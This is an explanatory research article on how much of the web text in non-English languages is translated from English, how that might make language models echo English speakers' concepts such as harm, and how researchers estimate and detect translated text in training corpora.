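# Translated English text in non-English training data and its effect on the concepts language models learn

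## What translated text is and how English could shape a model's concepts in other languages

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn languages from text, much of it from the web. In many languages, a good part of that text was translated from English by people or software. When someone asks a model in Indonesian or Swahili whether an act is harmful, the answer may therefore come from what speakers of that language wrote or from what English speakers wrote, in translation. It is hard to tell which, because translated text is only one of several ways English can influence a model.

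### From an English web page to training text

A reader looking for an Indonesian guide to orchid care would probably find one on wikiHow, a website of illustrated how-to guides. *WikiLingua* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2020) collected the site's guides in 18 languages and reported that human translators had produced most of the non-English ones from English versions. It matched 47,511 Indonesian articles, each covering one method from a guide, to English counterparts. The English orchid guide advises readers to mist the plants daily if the humidity at home is below 40%. That is sensible in a heated Chicago flat in January, but even a good translation of the advice has almost no use in Jakarta, where the air is humid all year.

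wikiHow employs reviewers, and much of the translated web does not. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked up 100 sentences that existed in many languages at once. Most came from low-effort advice articles, on being taken more seriously at work, for example, or tips for new boat owners. The English showed no sign of being a translation. They concluded that the publishers probably wrote the articles in English to earn advertising money and ran them through machine translation in bulk, and that text of this kind makes up a large fraction of the web in languages with little text of their own.

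Pages like these become training data through a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl is a free public archive of pages collected this way, and developers build many of their training collections, or corpora, from it. One such corpus, FineWeb2, covers more than a thousand languages, all processed in the same way. Software guesses the language of each page, discards pages that look like junk, and deletes duplicates. None of these steps checks whether a page is a translation.

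Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, used an AI agent to search for systematic defects in the 26.5 million documents of the Slovak part of FineWeb2. The agent flagged 73,835 pages as an apparent machine-translation farm. A native speaker then judged 14 of them without knowing where they came from, and marked one as defective, meaning junk or not properly Slovak. These labels don't show whether the pages are translations, but the result suggests that a filter for bad text would let most of them through.

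Translated text need not come from English, either. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) found that African languages often get more than three quarters of their crawled text from religious sites. Much of that text is presumably translated scripture, whose ideas predate the English language.

The first and by far the largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable. Nothing marks the orchid guide as a translation, so it is treated like any other Indonesian page. Developers sometimes follow this with continued pretraining, which is more of the same training on a new corpus,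 such as native text in one language. Native text is text first written in the language in which it appears.

Post-training comes later and shapes how the model answers. It uses instructions with good answers, people's preferences between answers, and examples of what to refuse. This data can also include wikiHow pages. *MURI* (2024), a project on instruction data for languages that have little of it, took wikiHow pages in 18 languages, used each "How to" title as the instruction, and built the answer from the text beneath it. A model can therefore be trained twice on a page translated from English, first as ordinary Vietnamese or Turkish text and then as an example of how to answer a question in that language.

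A language model represents a word or sentence as a long list of numbers, called its representation. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists, so researchers can compare lists to measure how similar two ideas are in the model. Word embeddings are an older and simpler version that gives each word one fixed list. A model's concept of harm is everything the model groups under that word, and it shows in both the model's representations and its answers.

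Parallel data are sentences or documents paired with their translations. Ladhak and colleagues could match the same instruction for watering orchids in English, Spanish, Turkish, Russian and Vietnamese because each version has the same picture. A sentence paired across three or more languages is called multi-way parallel.

### Wording and content

The study of translations as a distinct kind of text owes much to Gellerstam's (1986) *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English*, which compared word frequencies in those novels with frequencies in novels originally written in Swedish. The paper popularized the term "translationese" for the systematic differences between the two. In 1993, the translation scholar Mona Baker argued that some of these differences come from translation itself, regardless of the languages involved. She took the features from others' small manual studies,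 treated them as hypotheses, and called for large corpora to test them.

On this account, translations tend to use simpler words and sentences, spell out connections that a native writer would leave implicit, and keep to conventional style. They also carry traces of the source language. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) reviews this work and extends it to machine translation, which uses a narrower range of words and word forms than native writing. Older systems also often followed the structure of the source very literally. Recent language models translate more fluently, but the web still contains the older systems' output.

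An invented Indonesian pair shows two of these features. A literal translation of "It is important for you to water your orchid regularly" would be:

*Adalah penting bagi Anda untuk menyiram anggrek Anda secara teratur.*

An Indonesian gardener would more likely write:

*Anggrek perlu disiram secara teratur.* ("Orchids need regular watering.")

The opening *adalah penting* copies "it is important", although standard Indonesian does not put *adalah* before an adjective. *Anda* ("you") appears twice, whereas readers of the native sentence infer it.

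A good editor could quickly turn the first sentence into the second, but the guide would still assume a dry, heated home. The editor would have changed the translation's form, which is its wording, but not its content, which is the topics, examples and assumptions that come with it. Content also depends on selection, since somebody decides what is worth translating. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues had professional linguists sort 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that existed in only two languages and 40.1% of those that existed in eight or more.

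Fiction translated into English also shows the effect of selection. In *The predictability of literary translation*, Piper, Erlin and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into classes, to distinguish about 10,600 translated works from as many originals. Using only function words such as "the" and "of", where much of translationese shows, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's hits that are correct with the share of real cases it finds; 1 is perfect.) Using only 30 topics, from which the team had tried to remove names, places and foreign words, it reached 0.87. Subject matter therefore distinguished these translations at least as reliably as style did, though the scores do not carry over to Indonesian web pages, because publishers choose novels for different reasons than advertising farms choose advice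 articles.

The content of translated text probably affects a model's concepts more than its form does. Odd syntax teaches a model odd syntax, but thousands of translated articles on being taken seriously at work could teach it what seriousness at work consists of, using only examples from English-speaking offices. Removing every clumsy sentence from the corpus would not test this hypothesis, because fluent translations could still carry the same content.

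### Four routes from English

English could shape a model's idea of harm in Indonesian through translated text in the Indonesian data, cross-lingual transfer from English text, post-training, or Indonesian speakers who have adopted the English idea. One way to separate these routes is to imagine training the same model again with all translated text in the Indonesian data replaced by an equal amount of native text on the same subjects.

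If translated text is responsible, the model's Indonesian answers should move towards those of Indonesian speakers. They should move furthest on subjects where translations had made up most of the text.

In cross-lingual transfer, a model uses what it learned from text in one language when it works in another. A model trained on a lot of English text about harm can attach the Indonesian word to a representation it already has, rather than learn the concept from scratch in Indonesian. The imagined experiment leaves the English data in place, so English-like answers should persist. They might weaken a little, though, because a translated guide and its English original are parallel data, which may help the model connect the two languages. Removing the guide could therefore also reduce transfer, so a drop in English-like answers would not prove that the content of the translations had caused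 those answers.

Post-training brings in English directly when developers write instructions and safety examples in English, and indirectly when they translate those examples into other languages. Few languages have large native collections of instructions, as Kunz points out, so developers commonly use translations instead. If post-training is the source of English-like answers, changing the pretraining text should make little difference. The tendency to give such answers should also be weak or absent in the pretrained model and appear after post-training. Anyone with access to both versions can test this.

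English can also shape a model's concepts through the speakers of other languages, who adopt English words and the ideas associated with them. Indonesian, for example, borrowed *gender* from English, and Indonesians now write about the idea in native text. Removing translations from the training data would change little in such cases, because the idea also appears in the native text. There would also be no error to correct, because a model that reproduces in Indonesian an idea that Indonesians hold is right about them, even if the idea first reached Indonesia in a translated book.

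English can influence a model through more than one of these routes at once, and in a commercial chatbot it probably does so through all of them. An experiment that removes translated text can measure how much that text contributes while leaving the other routes in place.

### The English echo

An English echo is a case in which English speakers and speakers of another language differ, and the model, used in that other language, sides with the English speakers. In numbers, let *e* be the share of English speakers who call some act harmful, *l* the share of Indonesian speakers who do, and *m* the share of the model's Indonesian answers that do. There is an echo when *m* lies closer to *e* than to *l*:

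|*m* − *e*| < |*m* − *l*|

Suppose *e* is 0.8, *l* is 0.4 and *m* is 0.75. The model is 0.05 away from English speakers and 0.35 away from Indonesian speakers, so its answer counts as an echo. Now suppose *l* is also 0.8. The two distances are equal whatever the model answers, so no answer would count as an echo, and we can't use the question to tell whether the model's view comes from English or Indonesian text. A test full of acts that everybody condemns is therefore useless for this purpose, even if the model gets every item right. Questions on which the groups differ only slightly are nearly as bad, because a survey's sampling error can be larger than the difference.

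A model's answers can also be close to those of English speakers by coincidence. For example, a model that calls almost everything harmful will seem to have picked up English speakers' judgments on any question where they are stricter than speakers of the other language. A sound test also needs questions where English speakers are more lenient.

An echo can come from translated text, cross-lingual transfer or post-training, so finding one does not show how it arose. If speakers of the language have adopted the English concept themselves, there is no echo, because the definition requires the model's concept to differ from theirs.

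### How far speakers differ

This assumes that speakers of different languages understand some words differently even when a dictionary translates them easily. *Anger* may be one such word. *Beyond English*, an article on psychological text analysis, reports that English speakers connect it mainly with wrath and rage, while the corresponding words in Austronesian languages, the family that includes Indonesian, are closer to pride. If Indonesian follows this pattern, a model that places the Indonesian word for anger near rage and far from pride may be echoing English.

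The broadest evidence on everyday words comes from Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. They compared 1,010 meanings, such as "dog" and "nose", across 41 languages from 10 families, using word embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia. For each word in one language, they measured its similarity to its 100 closest neighbours, then translated the word and its neighbours into a second language and measured the similarities there. The word's alignment is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions of translation. For instance, the English "beautiful" is close to "colourful", "love" and "delicate", but the French translations of these words are further from "beau", which lowers the alignment.

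| Words | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned words: numbers, time, close kin | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| "food" | 0.42 |
| "dog" | 0.37 |
| "sad" | 0.32 |
| "water" | 0.28 |
| "move" | 0.14 |
| "feather", "branch" | 0.12 |
| Benchmark: English against English, two different corpora | 0.53 on average |

The benchmark, English compared with itself, scores only 0.53, so a score of 0.37 for "dog" means the word is associated with much the same words in most languages. The words associated with "branch" differ more between languages, even though branches grow everywhere.

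Alignment scores follow culture, which they would not do if low scores were simply noise. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan compared 39 societies on 92 non-linguistic traits, including how people get their food and how they marry. The more traits two societies shared, the better their words aligned, even after controls for geographic distance and the history of the languages. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variance in alignment. A later study of 53 languages, *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, adds climate as a predictor.

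The score for any single word is rough. It correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar 201 Dutch and English translation pairs are, and at 0.29 for 192 Japanese and English pairs. Youn and colleagues had also reported a contrary result in 2016. They compared languages by which meanings share a single word (Hungarian *hét* means both "seven" and "week") and found that neighbouring or culturally similar languages matched no more closely than random ones. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan got a similar null result for culture when they used a measure of that kind. But it explained 6.5 times less of the variation in the Dutch and English ratings than their own measure did, which is a fair reason to prefer theirs for studying how people use words.

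The implications for words like "harm" and "fair" are less clear. Cultural similarity predicted alignment best for food and drink, time, animals and the body. For emotion and cognition, which are closer to moral vocabulary, the relation was among the weakest and not statistically significant. The study also found no link between alignment and how concrete a word is. However, *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) found that abstract meanings vary more than concrete ones across 35 languages, which would make moral words a good place to look for differences. Besides Wikipedia, Lewis and colleagues used essays that 38,500 speakers of the same languages had written in English for a language test, so the result does not rest on Wikipedia alone.

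The 2020 word list covers northern Eurasia, which leaves out Indonesian and Swahili. The embeddings also come from Wikipedia, and many of the smaller Wikipedias contain articles that editors translated from English. Such text would make a language's word meanings look closer to English than they are for its speakers, so the real differences would be larger than the measured ones. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan found similar results with film subtitles, but most subtitles are translations too.

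## Estimating how much of a language's web text is translated

Web pages rarely have reliable labels marking them as translations, so researchers have to estimate how much of a language's text is translated. The best-known estimate comes from Thompson and colleagues, who looked for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. Journalists have often misread its main number, and it doesn't include a translated share for the smallest languages. Researchers fill some of the gaps with hand checks, counts of Bible and Wikipedia pages, and searches for matching documents.

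### Matching sentences across languages

The data came from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. The pairs were found with LASER, a model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar representations whatever their language, by searching for each sentence's nearest neighbours in other languages. A generic sentence is similar to many others, so similarity alone is a poor guide to whether two sentences are translations. Each pair therefore has a margin score, which compares the similarity of the two sentences with the average similarity between each of them and its nearest neighbours. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 scores much higher if the neighbours average 0.6 than if they average 0.85.

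ccMatrix contains 10.9 billion such pairs. Thompson and colleagues merged them into groups, starting with the highest margin scores. Suppose the first pair is an English sentence about watering orchids and its Turkish version. Neither is in a group yet, so together they start one. If the next pair is the same English sentence and an Indonesian version, the Indonesian sentence joins the group. When the Turkish and Indonesian sentences later turn up as a pair, both already have a place and the program skips them. This leaves one group of three languages, and no sentence belongs to more than one group.

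Merging reduced the collection to 7.9 billion distinct sentences. Dropping near-duplicates, which mostly differed in punctuation or capital letters, left 6.4 billion in 90 languages.

The team estimated each language's share by dividing its number of distinct sentences with at least one match by its number of distinct sentences in the crawls. This gave 9.4% for English and 17.5% for French. Smaller languages also tend to be in larger groups. The average group size was 4.0 languages for the ten largest languages in the collection and 8.6 for the ten smallest.

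These figures come from the June 2024 revision. The published version, which has the same abstract, appeared that August in the Findings volume of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The table shows how the sentences change as groups get larger.

| | 2 languages | 3–4 | 5–7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups (millions) | 1,368 | 573 | 177 | 70 |
| Sentences (millions) | 2,736 | 1,895 | 1,004 | 745 |
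| Share of all sentences in groups | 42.9% | 29.7% | 15.7% | 11.7% |
| Translation quality score | 74.5 | 72.7 | 70.4 | 68.3 |
| Length of English sentences (characters) | 103.7 | 86.0 | 71.2 | 59.9 |
| Topic: conversation and opinion | 22.5% | 29.9% | 33.3% | 40.1% |
| Topic: news and information | 12.2% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Topic: law and government | 7.2% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Topic: religion | 3.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

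### What the 57% refers to

Two news articles misreported what Thompson and colleagues found. Vice's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine* reported that over half of the sentences on the web had translations in two or more languages. Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* said the study found that 57% of online content is AI-generated or AI-translated.

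The 57.1% figure comes from the second and third rows of the table. Groups of three or more languages contain 1,895 + 1,004 + 745 = 3,644 million sentences, which is 57.1% of the collection's 6,379 million. (The paper's text gives the 3,644 million as 3.63 billion, a small slip.) The collection includes only sentences that have a match in another language, so 57.1% is the share of matched sentences that exist in three or more languages. The calculation leaves out sentences without a match, which make up most of the crawled text in English and French.

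The popular reading cannot be right for English, because by the paper's own figure only 9.4% of English sentences have a match in any other language, so 57% cannot have matches in two. For French, the figure is 17.5%. If about 57.1% of those matched sentences exist in three or more languages, as in the collection as a whole, then roughly 10% of all French sentences do (0.175 × 0.571). The paper gives no figure for the entire web.

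### The case for machine translation

Matching sentences have the same meaning, but the match doesn't show whether a person or a machine translated them. Thompson and colleagues inferred this from translation quality. They scored a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions with CometQE, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation and doesn't need a human translation for comparison. The average score fell from 74.5 for groups of two matching sentences to 68.3 for groups of eight or more. It fell in every direction, by between 3.3 points (Japanese to English) and 8.8 (Chinese to English), and the French and German pairs showed the drop at every sentence length. The team concluded that machines had produced most of the translations in large groups.

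The merging procedure might explain part of the drop. Two sentences can end up in the same group because each matched a third, so larger groups could contain more bad matches. However, sentences in large groups had higher margin scores, and worse matches should have lower ones. The team also found that LASER rated machine translations as closer to the source than human ones, by about 2.8 points out of 100 on texts from a 2022 translation competition. One would therefore expect machine translations to have high margin scores.

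A larger weakness is that the eight directions involve only English, German, French, Chinese and Japanese, so the claim about smaller languages extends the result to languages whose translations nobody scored. Some informal evidence supports the claim. The makers of ParaCrawl, another collection of parallel data, told the team that in small languages with popular translation software, simple rules for spotting translation plug-ins removed most of the parallel text they had crawled. Mehak Dhaliwal, who co-wrote the paper, told Vice that the project began because colleagues who spoke such languages had noticed how much of the web in them looked machine-translated.

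### What the sentence count misses

The method does not show which sentence in a group is the original. When an English sentence matches a Swahili one, both count as having a translation, even though at most one of them is a translation of the other. Most of the 9.4% for English are probably originals. If every group has at most one original, at least 6,379 − 2,188 = 4,191 million sentences in the whole collection, or 66%, are translations. This calculation gives no minimum for a single language, because its sentences could in principle be the originals in all their groups. That is very unlikely for a small language, where most matched sentences are probably translations.

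The 36 smallest of the 90 languages have no share either, because calculating one requires the total number of crawled sentences, which the ccMatrix team had published only for the 54 largest. The paper's conclusion that machine translation makes up a large part of the web in smaller languages is therefore partly an extrapolation from a trend among the larger ones. The conclusion also doesn't apply to languages that translation software did not support at the time, as the authors point out.

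Other errors could push the estimate up or down. The share comes out too low because LASER misses more translations in small languages, and because a translation has no match if the crawler never saved the original. However, Common Crawl follows links, and pages often link to their own translations, so the crawls may contain a higher share of translated pages than a random sample of the web would. LASER is also more likely to detect machine translations than human ones, so the collection probably has too few human translations. The French figure of 17.5% is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum.

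### Which moral content gets translated

The lower rows of the table matter most for a model's ideas about right and wrong. The share of religious text grows from 3.4% to 5.4%, and the share of conversation and opinion also grows. The share of law and government text falls from 7.2% to 4.8%, and the share of news also falls.

Some of this may come from how the linguists sorted the sentences. Their instructions put both a line about a warrior who trusts his own abilities and a forum post asking someone to go away under conversation and opinion, so the category includes many sentences with no clear topic. Sentences in the largest groups are also shorter, at about 60 characters compared with 104 in groups of two, which makes them harder to classify. This could inflate the share of opinion at the expense of law. It explains the rise in religion less well, since short religious sentences should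 be misclassified in the same way. The paper does not report the number of sentences per group size. If the linguists read 2,500 for each, the sampling error on the religion and law figures would be about one percentage point, which is smaller than either change.

The moral content that spreads through mass translation seems to be mostly advice about personal conduct, with some religion. Some of the opinion sentences came from advice articles about deciding to be happy and being careful about one's choices. Statutes, court decisions and political arguments, where a society works out its public rules, make up less of it. If the same holds in Swahili, a model's Swahili answers about how to treat a difficult colleague are more likely to echo English text than its answers about land inheritance are. This is a guess based on the sentences' topics, since nobody has counted the moral judgements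 in them.

### Reading samples by hand

A more direct approach is to have speakers of a language read a random sample of its corpus. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues did this for web-crawled datasets in *Quality at a Glance* (2022), concentrating on the languages with the least data. One of the datasets, WikiMatrix, had 135 million sentence pairs in 85 languages. Developers were already training on such datasets, but almost nobody had checked them sentence by sentence.

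*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) applied the same kind of audit to its own corpus. In a sample of 72 languages, the median quality score was 80%. The most common fault was text in the wrong language (16% on average), followed by boilerplate and other low-quality text (10%). These audits are good at finding text that is useless for training, but, like filters for bad text, they would presumably not flag fluent translations.

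Later audits come closer to measuring how much text is translated. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* describes HPLT v2, a corpus covering 193 languages. The team first removed pages whose HTML code contained traces of translation software. They then read samples in 22 languages, with 50 documents from each of four groups of crawls, and marked those that looked unnatural. On average, about 10% did, and in some languages up to 30%. Common Crawl pages from 2017 to 2020 looked unnatural about half as often as pages from the other three groups. The team also ran a genre classifier, which labelled 3.3% of the English documents as machine translations.

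The next release spelled out what "unnatural" meant. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, told readers to look for word lists written for search engines, large amounts of boilerplate, and "very obvious machine translation". Native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read 348 documents each on average. The 95% confidence intervals for the unnatural share included:

| Language | Unnatural documents |
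|---|---|
| Czech | 24–30% |
| Japanese | 13–23% |
| French | 10–21% |
| Hindi | 1–6% |
| Yoruba | 0–5% |
| Catalan | 0–1% |

These intervals cover only sampling error. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%, so the Czech figure depends far more on the reader than on the sample of documents. The ranking is also nearly the reverse of what Thompson and colleagues' work would predict, with Yoruba near the bottom and Japanese near the top. This doesn't refute their work, because text can be unnatural without being translated, like a spam page originally written in Japanese, and a well-translated Yoruba sermon can read naturally.

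### Bibles and Wikipedias

For many small languages, web addresses are a better guide to how much text is translated than readers' impressions. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) inspected over 500 languages by hand, then checked where the documents in each of their 1,868 corpora came from. (A language written in two scripts has two corpora.) In 1,320 of the corpora, or about 70%, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Only 474 of the 1,868 corpora have more than a thousand documents, and some have fewer than 20.

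Language identification software probably makes this worse. For many small languages, the only clean text available to train it was the Bible, so it is likely to identify the language of scripture more reliably than that of a football forum. HPLT 3.0, which covers fewer and larger languages, still has up to 25 corpora, mainly in African languages, in which biblical pages make up more than half of the documents.

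Bible pages are nearly all translations, but their ideas did not come from English, so an estimate should count them separately.

Wikipedia is harder to classify, because editors translate some articles and write others from scratch. Chen (2026) checked the edit histories of 889 articles in 20 languages for *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*. The articles covered concepts such as karma, democracy and censorship, and neutral ones such as chemical elements. Chen flagged an article if someone had created it with Wikipedia's translation tool, if its creator's username ended in "bot", or if accounts with such names made up more than half of the editors in its last 30 revisions.

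The flags caught 13.3% of articles overall, including 13% in Vietnamese, 15% in Hindi and 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106). Most European editions were at or below 7%. These figures only approximate translation rates. They can be inflated by articles that a bot created from a database without translating anything, but they also leave out translations that people made by hand or before the tool existed. For Swahili, it is unclear whether the figure is too high or too low. The sample also consists of well-known concepts, while a typical Swahili article may be about a village or a footballer.

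Another of Chen's measurements suggests that close translation is not the norm across the 20 editions. Chen used a model similar to LASER to measure how far apart the opening sections of matching articles are in meaning. The average distance was 0.215 for neutral concepts, compared with 0.062 for professional translations of the same text in passages of about the same length. If most articles were close translations of one another, their average distance should be much nearer to 0.062. However, the 0.215 figure is an average over all pairs of languages, so it could hide a good deal of translation from English into Swahili.

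### Matching whole documents

Sentence matching can go wrong when people in different countries independently write the same short sentence, such as "Thank you for your help". Whole documents almost never match by accident. *DocHPLT* (O'Brien, Malik and colleagues, 2025) paired documents in 50 languages with English ones and published the counts for each language. Dividing a language's count by its total number of documents, which is listed in HPLT v2's documentation, gives a rough estimate of the share with an English match.

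| Language | Documents in HPLT v2 | Matched with an English document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 367,000 | 137,000 | 37% |
| Xhosa | 63,000 | 21,000 | 33% |
| Swahili | 1.4 million | 178,000 | 13% |
| Hindi | 13.7 million | 1.3 million | 10% |
| Turkish | 117 million | 3.8 million | 3% |
| Nepali | 2.8 million | 74,000 | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 101 million | 1.9 million | 2% |
| Japanese | 418 million | 3.9 million | 1% |

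As with sentences, smaller languages generally have larger shares. Size is not the only factor, since Nepali has about twice as many documents as Swahili and less than a quarter of its share. The Nepali figure may be too low, because the HPLT tools lose more text in non-European languages with non-Latin scripts. Maltese has a high share because it is an official language of the European Union, which publishes its laws in Maltese. Translated laws, such as fisheries regulations, won't teach a model much about English speakers' morals.

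All of these shares probably underestimate how much of the text on the web is translated. They leave out translations from languages other than English, translations whose English original the crawler didn't save, and pages that HPLT had already removed for traces of translation software. On the other hand, a few of the matched documents must be originals that someone translated into English.

The matched text also differs in content from Thompson and colleagues' advice articles. Burchell and colleagues found that the most frequent phrases in the larger parallel datasets came from hotel pages and legal notices, whereas the smaller datasets had more local content, such as the names of places and politicians, probably from news sites. The two sources may cover different parts of the translated web. Document matching finds sites that maintain proper versions in two languages, and HPLT's filter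 removes many pages that a plug-in translated automatically.

### More recent crawls

Nobody appears to have repeated Thompson and colleagues' count on crawls made after February 2020, so their figures predate ChatGPT and the better translations that language models now produce. HPLT v2 provides some of the data for an update. It includes a multi-way parallel collection of 16.7 billion sentence pairs across 1,275 language pairs, from crawls that mostly end in 2022. But the collection links languages only through shared English sentences, so it would miss an Arabic text with Turkish and Urdu translations but no English one.

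The closest current estimate is for AI-written text rather than translated text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

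Some of that 17.0% is presumably translation, since an article that a language model translates into Thai is also model-written text. We can't derive a translated share from this number, because the detectors may well miss the output of older translation software and they also flag articles that a model composed in Thai. The number does suggest that at least three kinds of page are now common: those a person wrote in the original language, translations, and those a model composed. Even the last kind could contain ideas that the model got from English text.

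The study's way of handling detector errors is worth copying. The detectors flagged some pages in crawls from before 2022, when AI text was rare, and the team used these crawls to estimate how often the detectors mistake human writing for AI text. They also left one detector out of the non-English analysis because it had caught only 15% of the AI text in a multilingual test. Estimating translation this way requires another source of text that is certainly native, because free machine translation has been online since 1997 and no large crawl is old enough to be free of it.

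### Running an estimate for a new language

The order below puts cheap and reliable checks first, so that speakers of the language only have to judge the documents that remain.

1. **Choose the corpus and the unit.** Use the text that the model was trained on, if it is available, and count words as well as documents, because a chapter of scripture is longer than a product page. Leave out any data that the developers translated on purpose, since they already know how much of it there is.
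2. **Check the language.** Penedo and colleagues found that text from a larger, related language sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. In HPLT 3.0, between 66% and 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian.
3. **Sort by website.** Put Bible sites in one pile and Wikipedia in another. For Wikipedia, check edit histories for the translation tool, as Chen did, and have a speaker compare a sample of the other articles with their English versions.
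4. **Search the HTML for translation plug-ins.** This has to happen before text extraction, which deletes the evidence. If only the extracted text survives, look up a sample of the pages again in Common Crawl.
5. **Match the remaining documents with English ones,** and with those of any other language from which people often translate, such as French in Senegal or Russian in Kazakhstan. Record how many languages each document exists in, and check a sample to see which version came first.
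6. **Have at least two speakers read a random sample of what is left.** Ask whether each text is a translation, which is a different question from whether it is good. Mix in some texts known to be native and some known to be translated, without telling the readers, to find out how often they are wrong.
7. **Correct for the readers' errors and add up the piles.** Let *f* be the share of texts that the readers call translated, *s* the share of real translations they catch, and *w* the share of native texts they wrongly call translated. The corrected share is (*f* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

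Suppose the readers label 20% of the remaining texts as translated, correctly identify 80% of the known translations and mislabel 10% of the known native texts as translated. The corrected share is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%. Suppose also that Bible pages make up 30% of the corpus, Wikipedia 10%, pages with a plug-in or an English original another 10%, and the remaining texts 50%. If 40% of the Wikipedia text is translated, translated text makes up 30 + 4 + 10 + 7 = 51% of the corpus. Translated text outside the Bible pages makes up 21% of the corpus, and that is the most that could have come from English web pages. If the two readers disagree as much as the Czech ones did, it is better to calculate the total separately for each reader and publish both results.

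## Telling whether a particular document was translated

An estimate of how much of a corpus was translated can be corrected for misclassified pages if someone has measured how common those mistakes are. But an experiment that removes translated text from a corpus has to decide whether each document was translated. Classifiers do this almost perfectly in some laboratory tests, but much less reliably on text unlike their training examples.

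"Translation detection" can refer to three tasks: distinguishing native from translated text, distinguishing human from machine translations, and identifying the language a translation came from. A detector's accuracy on one task doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on the others. Someone studying a model's concept of harm mainly needs to know whether a text is native and, if it isn't, whether it came from English. Whether a person or a machine translated it matters less, because a careful human translation of an American advice column into Indonesian has the same content as a machine translation.

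### Function words and sentence patterns

Baroni and Bernardini (2006), in *A new approach to the study of translationese*, trained classifiers to separate native Italian articles on geopolitics from translated ones. The classifiers were right 86.7% of the time, well above the average accuracy of ten people who tried the same task, five of them professional translators. The classifiers relied largely on function words and parts of speech, especially personal pronouns and adverbs.

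Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, used speeches from the European Parliament, some given in English and some translated into English from Finnish, French, German, Italian or Spanish. They cut the text into chunks of just under 2,000 words and reduced each chunk to 300 numbers, the frequencies of 300 function words. This kept the classifier from using the subject of a speech as a clue. It learned a weight for each word, added up the weighted frequencies, and labelled 96.7% of new chunks correctly. Some of the words differed a good deal in frequency:

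| Word | Original English | Translated English |
|---|---|---|
| therefore | 0.153% | 0.287% |
| furthermore | 0.012% | 0.048% |
| also | 0.460% | 0.657% |
| actually | 0.065% | 0.042% |
| he | 0.286% | 0.115% |

Translators tend to spell things out, which may explain why translations use "therefore" more often and "he" less often, since a translator may write "the man" instead. These differences don't help much with a short text. Even in translations, "furthermore" makes up only about one word in 2,000, so a single sentence will almost never contain it.

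A classifier can also count sequences of parts of speech. For example, *adalah* followed by an adjective, as in the literal orchid sentence, should be rare in native Indonesian. *Found in Translation* (2017) used sequences of three parts of speech in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and got over 95% accuracy in both English and French. Function words alone gave about the same accuracy.

*Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification* (2021) found that neural networks that learn their own features from the text beat classifiers with hand-made features by more than 20 percentage points. *Explaining Translationese* (2022) attributed the advantage to the learned features, because an older type of classifier did about as well as the network when given the network's features.

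### Text unlike the training examples

In most of these tests, the training and test texts came from the same collection. When Koppel and Ordan trained on the parliamentary speeches and tested on newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean, accuracy fell to 64.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In the other direction, it was 58.8%. Changing only the source language also lowered accuracy. A classifier trained on translations from one Romance language and tested on another was right 84.5% to 91.5% of the time, but pairing Finnish with a Romance language gave 56% to 62%. Training on both collections together brought accuracy back to 90.5%, so the training examples should cover several genres and the languages people actually translate from.

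Each target language needs its own classifier too. The word "also" is a sign of translation in English, but in German a high frequency of *auch* ("also") was the strongest sign of native text in a classifier that Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) built in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*.

A classifier can also learn to separate texts by topic instead of by translation, which is harder to notice. Suppose the native examples come from football forums and the translated ones from wikiHow. The classifier can score well by learning to recognize football, and will then flag a native Indonesian article about orchids as translated. Removing everything it flags would remove native writing on the subjects that translations cover, which is the text a fair comparison needs most. *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (2016)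 found that differences between domains are generally stronger than the traces of translation, so the risk is highest for methods that use every word.

Length and repetition can mislead a classifier in the same way. To avoid this, *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) matched the two classes on paragraph length and weighted each of *n* translations of the same paragraph by 1/*n*.

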